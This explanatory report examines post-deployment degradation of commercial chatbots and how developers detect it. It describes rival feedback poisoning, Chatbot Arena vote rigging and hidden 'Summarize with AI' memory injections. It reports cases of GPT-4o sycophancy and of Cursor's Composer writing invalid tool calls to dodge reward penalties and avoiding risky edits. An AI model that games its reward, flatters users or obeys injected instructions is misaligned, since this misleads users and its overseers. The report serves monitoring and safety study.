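For some tasks, developers can train a model without users' opinions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that false raters cannot corrupt rewards that are checked automatically, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers cannot use this method for the tone of a cover letter, because no automatic check for it exists.

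### How far the experiments resemble a commercial chatbot

Nobody in these studies attacked a live chatbot. Hillel and colleagues built the feedback logs themselves and set the share of false ratings at a tenth. A rival wouldn't know which conversations a developer keeps, how much weight they get or what else goes into training. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may also have filters that outsiders can't examine.

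Two hundred false hearts would be 0.2% of the roughly 100,000 that Meta's reward model learned from. That might be enough to plant a claim that no honest user contradicts, but it would hardly affect a quality that honest users rate all the time.

Using a reward model may offer some protection. Hillel and colleagues didn't use one and trained their chatbot directly on the ratings. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, earlier work that did use a reward model had to corrupt at least 4% of the data, even with a trigger. But in Wei and Zhang's image experiments, the attack reached the generator through the reward model. The models were also small by current standards, and no one has shown that the same few hundred ratings would skew a leading model.

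The language-model experiments inserted all their false feedback in a single stretch of training, which is their biggest limitation as evidence about gradual misalignment. A patient saboteur would spread the false ratings over many updates, and it is unclear how well that would work. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, so honest feedback between attacks might undo some of the damage. Only the image experiments have followed an attack through repeated rounds of retraining.

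### The search for real cases

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a company corrupting the feedback that a rival's AI model trains on. Wei and Zhang describe this only as a hypothetical scenario. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since feedback logs are private and a victim might blame its own training. The evidence for a commercial threat therefore comes from experiments and from what companies have done in similar situations.

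The nearest commercial behaviour involves self-promotion. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which free software made easy to add. Clicking one opened the visitor's own AI assistant and told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such instructions from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products.

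These companies weren't trying to damage an AI developer, and they targeted the saved memory of one person's assistant, so the model stayed the same for everyone else. Their success varied between assistants and over time, but the episode shows that legitimate businesses will secretly manipulate AI systems when it is cheap and might bring in customers. Microsoft could find the instructions because they were written into links that passed through email, whereas a false thumbs-up leaves no such trace outside the developer's own records.

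A rival can hurt a competitor more directly through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how an attacker could identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which model wrote a reply, and then vote against that model every time. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also found that false votes could raise or lower a chosen model's rank.

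In simulations for the first of these papers, 1,315 false votes pushed the top model down to fifth place. Casting them would have taken the attacker about 82,000 conversations, because the target appeared in only a small fraction of conversations. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and voting limits, and was adding a login and further checks. In January 2025, its operators knew of no real attempts at manipulation. A successful attack would lower a competitor's ranking without changing its model, so the attacker wouldn't have to wait for a model update.

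## Case reports: slow and sudden failures in commercial AI systems

Some commercial AI systems have got worse after release for reasons other than sabotage, and their developers have explained some of these failures in detail. The cases can be compared by what changed, how fast it changed, who noticed, how long that took and what fixed it. Most of this information comes from the companies, which know the most about what happened but also have reputations to protect.

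### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

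The update did well on almost every check that OpenAI ran. Its scores on fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good. In the A/B test, users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In a final informal check, experienced staff talked to the model, and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it.

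The two accounts differ on how specific the staff's warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

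OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away about absurd flattery. One user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about a day later, five days after the release began.

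It is unclear why the trial users and the public reacted so differently. The favourable average in the A/B test may have hidden some users who strongly disliked the new version. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers. OpenAI conceded that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A jump on top of an earlier drift

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

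There were signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out late that month, so some of them may have been using an earlier version.

OpenAI was already training on users' choices before it added the thumbs-up signal. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day. OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, though people liked the model.

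The April update to GPT-4o was therefore a sudden failure that added to an earlier drift. At least one earlier version was already sycophantic, and the rollback removed only the sycophancy that the April update had added. The evidence for the drift is much weaker than the evidence for the sudden failure. It consists of emails, employees' recollections and Altman's remark, because OpenAI hasn't published measurements of sycophancy for successive versions. Two sycophantic updates are also too few to establish a slow drift over many updates.

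The milder problem lasted much longer than the severe one. Users had HH for five days, while GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many crises the chatbot caused or how much any one update contributed, but HH can't account for problems that continued through the spring and summer.

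### The protests when OpenAI retired GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days of their protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The new model's lack of warmth also became a commercial concern. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Around the same time, Altman announced that ChatGPT could become friendlier again because the company had reduced the serious mental health risks.

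This is the most direct evidence in these cases that competition can pressure a company to undo a correction, but it is one manager's judgement, which four employees passed on to reporters. They gave no figures on how many users had left for a competitor, and no evidence that those users left because they missed the flattery.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal report, adds that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, a reason OpenAI hadn't given publicly.

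The 0.1% figure understates how many people liked the model, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put that 0.1% at about 100,000 people, while the Journal suggested that the number could be several times higher. Some users tried to recreate the model. A petition to keep it attracted more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

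The protesters wanted different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Others objected to losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger collection of about 57,000 posts and found that roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. A developer who read all these posts as requests for a more flattering chatbot would misread many of them.

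The protests make it harder to say what users wanted from GPT-4o. Many of the protesters had used the model for months and kept paying for it after hearing the criticism, which is better evidence of a preference than a quick thumbs-up. But Wei and colleagues' model of changing tastes suggests that GPT-4o may have led these users to like the way it behaved. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) discusses the protests as grief over a lost attachment, and notes that no earlier study had measured whether the newer models were colder.

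These users experienced the correction itself as a sudden failure. OpenAI had one default model for hundreds of millions of people, and making it safer for some of them made it worse in the view of others.

### The spread of goblins in ChatGPT

A harmless habit is better evidence of slow change than the GPT-4o case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit became noticeable with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and grew in later models. A single mention in an answer could be charming, so there was no obviously bad answer to investigate.

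The cause was a reward that OpenAI used to train its models to play "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Without realising it, the company gave especially high rewards for metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it later examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

The habit then spread to users who hadn't chosen that personality. As mentions of creatures increased during training in answers written with the Nerdy instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI also used answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning as examples for later training, and many of GPT-5.5's examples contained goblins or gremlins. This is a self-consuming loop in a commercial product, where OpenAI's reward took the place of users'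 choices. OpenAI didn't report how much of the increase came from reusing the answers.

Users first complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

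After the launch of GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. This time, OpenAI compared personalities and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the increase. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions. Finding the cause of a learned habit may fix only the models whose training hasn't started.

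Few people would switch chatbots because theirs mentioned goblins, so this case provides no evidence of commercial damage. It does show that a small reward can change a commercial model's behaviour over several generations before anyone traces the cause. The investigation was unusually easy because OpenAI could count a single word, which would not work if a chatbot became slightly less willing to criticise cover letters.

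### Unwanted habits in Cursor's coding model

Cursor could update its coding model, Composer, more than 30 times in a week at one release every five hours. A shift spread gradually over many updates could therefore be complete within days.

Jackson and colleagues describe a second unwanted habit in Composer, besides asking questions to avoid risky edits. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call, which is a request in an exact format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls in training as examples of bad behaviour.

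Cursor's monitoring revealed the fall in edits, but Jackson and colleagues don't say who noticed the broken calls, how many versions showed either behavior, or whether customers complained.

They argue that training on real use makes such tricks easier to catch, because users who are trying to get work done will object, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. But users' objections help only if they affect the reward, and Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls.

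An A/B test could also have missed that the model was avoiding risky edits. Cursor reports that in a test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If Cursor calculates the first figure as a share of the edits made, a model could improve it by avoiding risky edits. Cursor could detect this by checking the total number of edits.

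### Faults in Claude that training did not cause

Users of Anthropic's Claude have also complained of declining quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that affected the servers running Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three more that affected the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products.

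| What changed | Began | Main fix | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers |
| A server setting was wrong | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 | Inconsistent answers |
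| Claude reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | A less intelligent assistant |
| The tool kept deleting earlier reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse coding |

None of these faults is gradual misalignment. Claude didn't learn any of the behaviour from its users, and reversing a setting or repairing the software stopped it. The developer still had the same detection problem, because at first it could see only a scattered rise in complaints.

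The first fault of 2025 sent some requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and from the outside it looked like a gradual decline. It initially affected only 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, the rest of the conversation was likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

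Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Some of the early complaints may have had another cause, since people also complain about models that haven't changed. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, it was still adding another affected model to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

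Similar problems recurred in spring 2026, when three faults in Anthropic's product began at different times and affected different users. Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints in Fortune on 14 April. Anthropic had already fixed two of the faults by then and introduced the third two days later, so the timing of public complaints is a poor guide to when a product changed.

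The lower reasoning setting also shows that users' recorded behaviour can be a misleading guide to their preferences. Anthropic had lowered the default because some users found that the model thought for so long that the product seemed frozen. When others complained that the model had become less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at the new default. Someone looking only at the settings could have concluded that they were satisfied. Anthropic reversed the change after customers said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose less reasoning for simple tasks.

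The reply limit had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing the instructions one line at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic restored the old instructions four days after release, whereas the lower reasoning setting stayed in place for more than a month. The reply limit may have been reversed sooner partly because an investigation was already under way when it was introduced.

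### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, failed in a way that was clearly not normal variation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around the chatbot accidentally added old instructions. Grok soon began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. xAI's staff noticed undesirable responses the next morning, and the company switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's explanation, and the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces it in full.

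To find the cause, xAI tested different parts of the instructions and identified three problematic passages. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of a post and to reply in an engaging, human way. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in the posts it was answering and to put engagement ahead of its core values. The company deleted them and retested Grok on simulations of the posts that had triggered the behavior.

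Grok is an imperfect comparison with the goblins because the update hadn't changed the underlying language model. xAI could delete the cause, while OpenAI had to change how it trained later models. Grok's failure also did far more harm. Public praise for Hitler would attract attention whether it appeared overnight or over six months, so we can't tell from the quick response to Grok how much of the difference in detection was due to how suddenly the failure appeared.

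### Why case reports contain so many jumps

A failure becomes a case report only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and decides to publish. Large, sudden failures are more likely to be reported. Suppose ten sudden failures and ten slow ones occur, and people publish reports on nine of the sudden ones but only two of the slow ones. Sudden failures would then make up more than 80% of the published cases but only half of all failures.

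The real cases are consistent with this kind of selection. OpenAI first measured the goblins while investigating a different complaint, and only because one researcher happened to have seen a few. Cursor could track how often its model made edits. With GPT-4o, the sudden jump drew attention to the slower drift. If OpenAI had not released HH in April, there would have been no rollback or public explanation, and GG's milder sycophancy might have attracted much less scrutiny.

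Companies also decide which failures to explain. Anthropic described its faults after weeks of public complaints, and xAI could hardly ignore Grok's posts. A company has less reason to explain a slow decline that its customers haven't noticed, especially while competing for them.

The small number of reported slow cases isn't evidence that slow failures are either rare or common, because the number of unnoticed cases could be large or close to zero. Published recovery times have a similar bias, since they leave out problems that nobody has found yet. To estimate what is missing, researchers would have to test deployed models at regular intervals, even when nobody is complaining.

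## Repeated measurements: did the model change, or its judges?

An outsider can look for unannounced changes to a chatbot by asking it the same questions on two dates. If the answers score worse the second time, the model has changed, provided the judges applied the same standard on both dates. That is easy to ensure for arithmetic, but when judges rate the quality of a conversation or a cover letter, their standards may have changed too.

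### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 83.6% to 35.2%, at counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval, which takes only simple arithmetic on the digits. GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts and became less willing to answer sensitive ones.

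These changes were much too large to be chance. Between March and June, GPT-4 changed its final answer to 67.6% of the happy-number questions. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out, the 2023 paper also reports that a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

The results seemed to confirm users' complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the results gave no evidence of lost ability. GPT-4 now responded differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different wording to get the same performance.

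The paper's figures partly support this objection. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite. Half of them were, so its score of 51.1% is roughly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. It had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. On the happy numbers, GPT-4 without the step-by-step instruction got about 27% right in March and 32% in June. The instruction added 57 points in March and only 3 in June, so nearly all of the fall came from the model no longer following it. The primes are less clear, because GPT-4's score without the instruction also fell, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

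For gradual misalignment, what a model does matters more than what it could do if prompted differently. A user who asks for step-by-step reasoning and gets only "No" has a worse assistant, even if a different prompt would have worked. But comparing two versions can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot to check whether a number like 17,077 is prime.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

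*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the harm people feared from GPT-4o. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 openings on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies or delusions of grandeur. Graders recorded four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including pushing back and suggesting outside help. They weighted each by its strength.

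The team accessed ChatGPT-5 through its API, the connection programmers use, in early October 2025. An earlier project, SpiralBench, had used the same 14 openings and the same model name in mid-August, shortly after ChatGPT-5's launch. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October that ratio had roughly reversed.

A change in the judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations and GPT-4o scored about the same in both months. OpenAI could update the model behind ChatGPT-5's API name without telling anyone. The change here was a large improvement, but a large decline could also have happened without notice.

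The test has the same weakness as the one from 2023, since measurements on two dates can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. The results may also differ from what ordinary users experienced. When Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants hold the conversations on ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed only about half as much harmful behaviour as it did through the API, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more. They didn't repeat the website test, so nobody knows whether the reversal was as large there.

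### Whether sycophancy is growing

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, looked for trends across the industry. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if the fitted trend showed no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

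One of the three findings that strengthened was that models praise whatever the user has said they like. But six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired, and newer models had also largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenged it. Gubailovsky (2026) therefore overgeneralized in the Russian magazine TechInsider, which reported the study under a headline saying that AI models flatter more and more.

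*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no upward trend. It asked 102 models from 17 companies about people's decisions and counted the considerations each model gave for and against what the person was already inclined to do. Every model gave more in favour, but newer models were no more one-sided than older ones. Separate measures of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either. Both studies could be right, because praising what someone likes and giving them one-sided advice are different behaviours.

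Neither study followed successive versions of one product, so a single chatbot could have become steadily more sycophantic while the average stayed level. Developers can also train against a weakness once somebody has published it, so the decline of 39 well-known weaknesses is little evidence about those nobody has described yet.

### AI judges change as well

Many repeat tests use an AI model to mark the answers, and newer judges can have different standards. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers by successive versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 18% of its reviews, while versions from Opus 5 on did so in 50% to 67%. Newer judges may also have seen the test material before. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 past submissions to one conference from their titles alone, whereas Opus 4.6 recognised one. A researcher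 who switched to the latest judge between tests could report a change even if the answers were identical.

*A Calibrated Instrument* uses the same judge for the before and after measurements, so any steady bias cancels out unless the model changes in a way the judge can't detect. It also compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much difference appears by chance.

Even then, the test conditions must stay the same. In one experiment, a small model learned from medical advice, up to three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Companies do adjust this setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026.

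Researchers can keep an old AI judge, but they can't keep a person's standards as they were in 2023.

### A million votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, held the models fixed and studied the judges. They used the public voting records of Chatbot Arena, where voters can pick the better of two answers, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

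The researchers kept votes on pairs in which neither model could change. Some were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, and others had weights that anyone could download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. For a vote on pair p, they estimated

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

Here α<sub>p</sub> is the pair's own level, which accounts for how good its two models are, so β measures how verdicts on the same two models changed from month to month.

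The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters judged fourteen pairs at least 50 times both in mid-to-late 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the rise is more certain than its speed. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that stayed in use for only about two months, so the long rise is pieced together from many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs that lasted six months or more, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

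Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That share showed no trend in 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. But in 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered.

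Meanwhile the models on the site got much better, and voters' standards rose about as fast. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet across all votes, including those on newer models, people rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Whether the same people became stricter

The trend could have appeared without anyone changing their mind, if lenient early users had left and stricter ones had arrived, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed individual voters. Among the 24,508 whose votes spanned at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. A smaller group judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and their verdicts on that pair became harsher by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is less precise because it uses only 11,642 votes.

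People also contradict themselves from one day to the next, but random inconsistency would produce as many milder verdicts as harsher ones, so it wouldn't push the same voters in one direction for months.

Later newcomers were stricter too. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. They hadn't learned this from voting on the site, so they probably arrived with higher standards, perhaps from using better chatbots elsewhere. Seeing a strong model did not make people harsher on their next vote, which suggests that standards rise through long experience rather than momentary contrast.

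"The same voter" here means the same network address. Several people in an office or household could share one, and one person could have several.

The researchers then tested other explanations by restricting or adjusting the votes.

| Possible explanation | Votes used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
| People asked harder questions | All votes, adjusted for language, content and difficulty | 1.63 points |
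| People asked harder questions | Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 points |
| Companies ran the same models differently | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 points |
| Companies ran the same models differently | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
| The voting page changed | All votes, counting only change between edits to the page | 1.03 points |
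| A few very active voters drove the trend | All but the most active 1% of voters | 1.65 points |

The rise shrinks in every row but never comes close to disappearing. Harder questions are still the most difficult explanation to rule out, because the records don't include the text of the prompts or answers. An AI model labelled each prompt's difficulty, but all the recorded features together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. People may have learned to probe chatbots' weak spots in ways the labels miss. However, such hidden differences would have to be large to account for the whole rise. If they shifted in step with the recorded ones, prompts would need to explain about 23% of the variation.

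### Subtracting the shared change

If voters become stricter toward all models, a developer can measure that change using models that have stayed the same and subtract it from the change in another model's rejection rate. Suppose voters reject an assistant's answers 15% of the time in January and 25% in June, and the rejection rate for unchanged models rises by 8 points over the same period. Stricter voting then accounts for 8 points of the assistant's 10-point increase, and the other 2 need a separate explanation.

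Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on eighteen models that had received many votes over at least four months. Taken separately, seventeen of them appeared to be getting significantly worse, although none had changed. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average apparent worsening from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still appeared to worsen significantly and one to improve significantly, so the correction isn't perfect.

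It also doesn't identify the cause, because subtraction removes anything that affects all the models alike, which would include both harder questions and stricter voters.

The same drift would affect a developer's own ratings. A thumbs-up is an absolute verdict, like "both are bad", so comparing this year's thumbs-up rate with last year's means comparing two standards. An A/B test largely avoids this because both groups rate answers during the same weeks. Old ratings also cause trouble in training, because an answer that earned approval in 2023 might not have earned it a year later. A reward model trained on both years would learn a mixture of the two standards.

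The records end in August 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, and voters' standards may have kept rising or levelled off. Arena's voters chose to spend their time comparing chatbots, so the general public may have become pickier more slowly than they did, or not at all.

### Separating a changed model from changed judges

Falling ratings alone therefore can't show that a model has become misaligned. A model could also become misaligned while its ratings stay steady, since users may grow to like whatever it gives them, as in the mathematical model of changing tastes.

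To tell the two apart, a developer needs to keep old answers and have people judge them again. Let R(v, t) be the share of version v's answers that people accept at time t. The change in ratings over a year then splits exactly into two parts:

$$R(\text{new}, \text{Dec}) - R(\text{old}, \text{Jan}) = [R(\text{new}, \text{Dec}) - R(\text{old}, \text{Dec})] + [R(\text{old}, \text{Dec}) - R(\text{old}, \text{Jan})]$$

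Suppose people accept 80% of an assistant's cover letters in January and 70% in December. In December the developer also mixes in unlabeled letters saved from January, and people accept 73% of those. The judges' higher standards account for 7 of the 10 lost points, and the model's decline accounts for the other 3.

This works only if both versions answer the same requests. Otherwise, harder requests in December would make the model look worse. To learn whether individuals had become stricter, the developer would also need some of the same people to judge on both dates. Arena comes close to this design by accident, but its unchanged models wrote new answers to new prompts each time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter check. They also propose showing people stronger or weaker AI models and then having everyone rate the same saved answers. That could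 show whether better models cause the higher standards. The Arena records can't, because models improved over time and other changes during the same period could also have raised standards.

### Whether a higher standard is a new preference

Users' preferences can move away from a model that never changes. People on Arena came to reject the same models more often, which could be because their preferences changed or for some other reason.

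An applicant who was happy with an assistant's letters in January might reject similar ones in December for any of three reasons. The applicant may have seen a rival's assistant write better ones, and so still wants an interview but has a new idea of how good a letter can be. Or employers may have grown used to polished letters, so that the January letter now wins fewer interviews. In that case the applicant's needs have risen, and an assistant that doesn't improve is falling behind them. Or the letter may work as well as ever, and the applicant has merely stopped being impressed.

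All three applicants would click "both are bad", and the vote can't show whether they demanded more or noticed more flaws. The steady ranking in 2024 does suggest that most people still preferred the same answers to the same alternatives, which points to higher expectations rather than a change in what they wanted. However, an overall average could hide opposite changes in different pairs.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting two figures, one against a fixed standard and one against users' current standard, because removing the drift entirely would also remove any real rise in people's needs. Counting the applicant's interviews would help settle whether the model or the applicant's standard had changed. The reason may matter less for competition, since a company whose model hasn't changed can still lose customers who have seen something better.

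## Why slow change is found late and what the delay costs

A developer that measures satisfaction carefully still has to decide whether a fall is real or due to chance. Waiting for more ratings makes the decision more reliable, but if the fall is real, it leaves users with a worse model for longer. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection and worked on it for factories long before chatbots existed.

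### How a running total detects a change

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users are satisfied with its answers, and the developer wants to know quickly if that falls to 60%. The simplest monitor, called a Shewhart chart, checks each day's ratings separately and raises an alarm on a very bad day. Its weakness, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, is that it ignores past observations. Twenty slightly bad days in a row might therefore never trigger it.

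The CUSUM method, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total W instead. Each new rating x changes the total according to how much likelier that rating would be after the fall than before it:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x_n)}{P_{\text{before}}(x_n)}\right)$$

A dissatisfied rating is twice as likely after the fall (40% against 20%), so each one adds log 2, or 0.69, to the total. A satisfied rating is less likely (60% against 80%), so each one subtracts 0.29. While 80% of users are satisfied, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total keeps returning to zero. Once only 60% are satisfied, the total rises by about 0.10 per rating on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

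A low threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a small shift begins at observation 500. A threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The quick detection was partly luck, since the average delay at a threshold of 2 would be roughly 200 observations.

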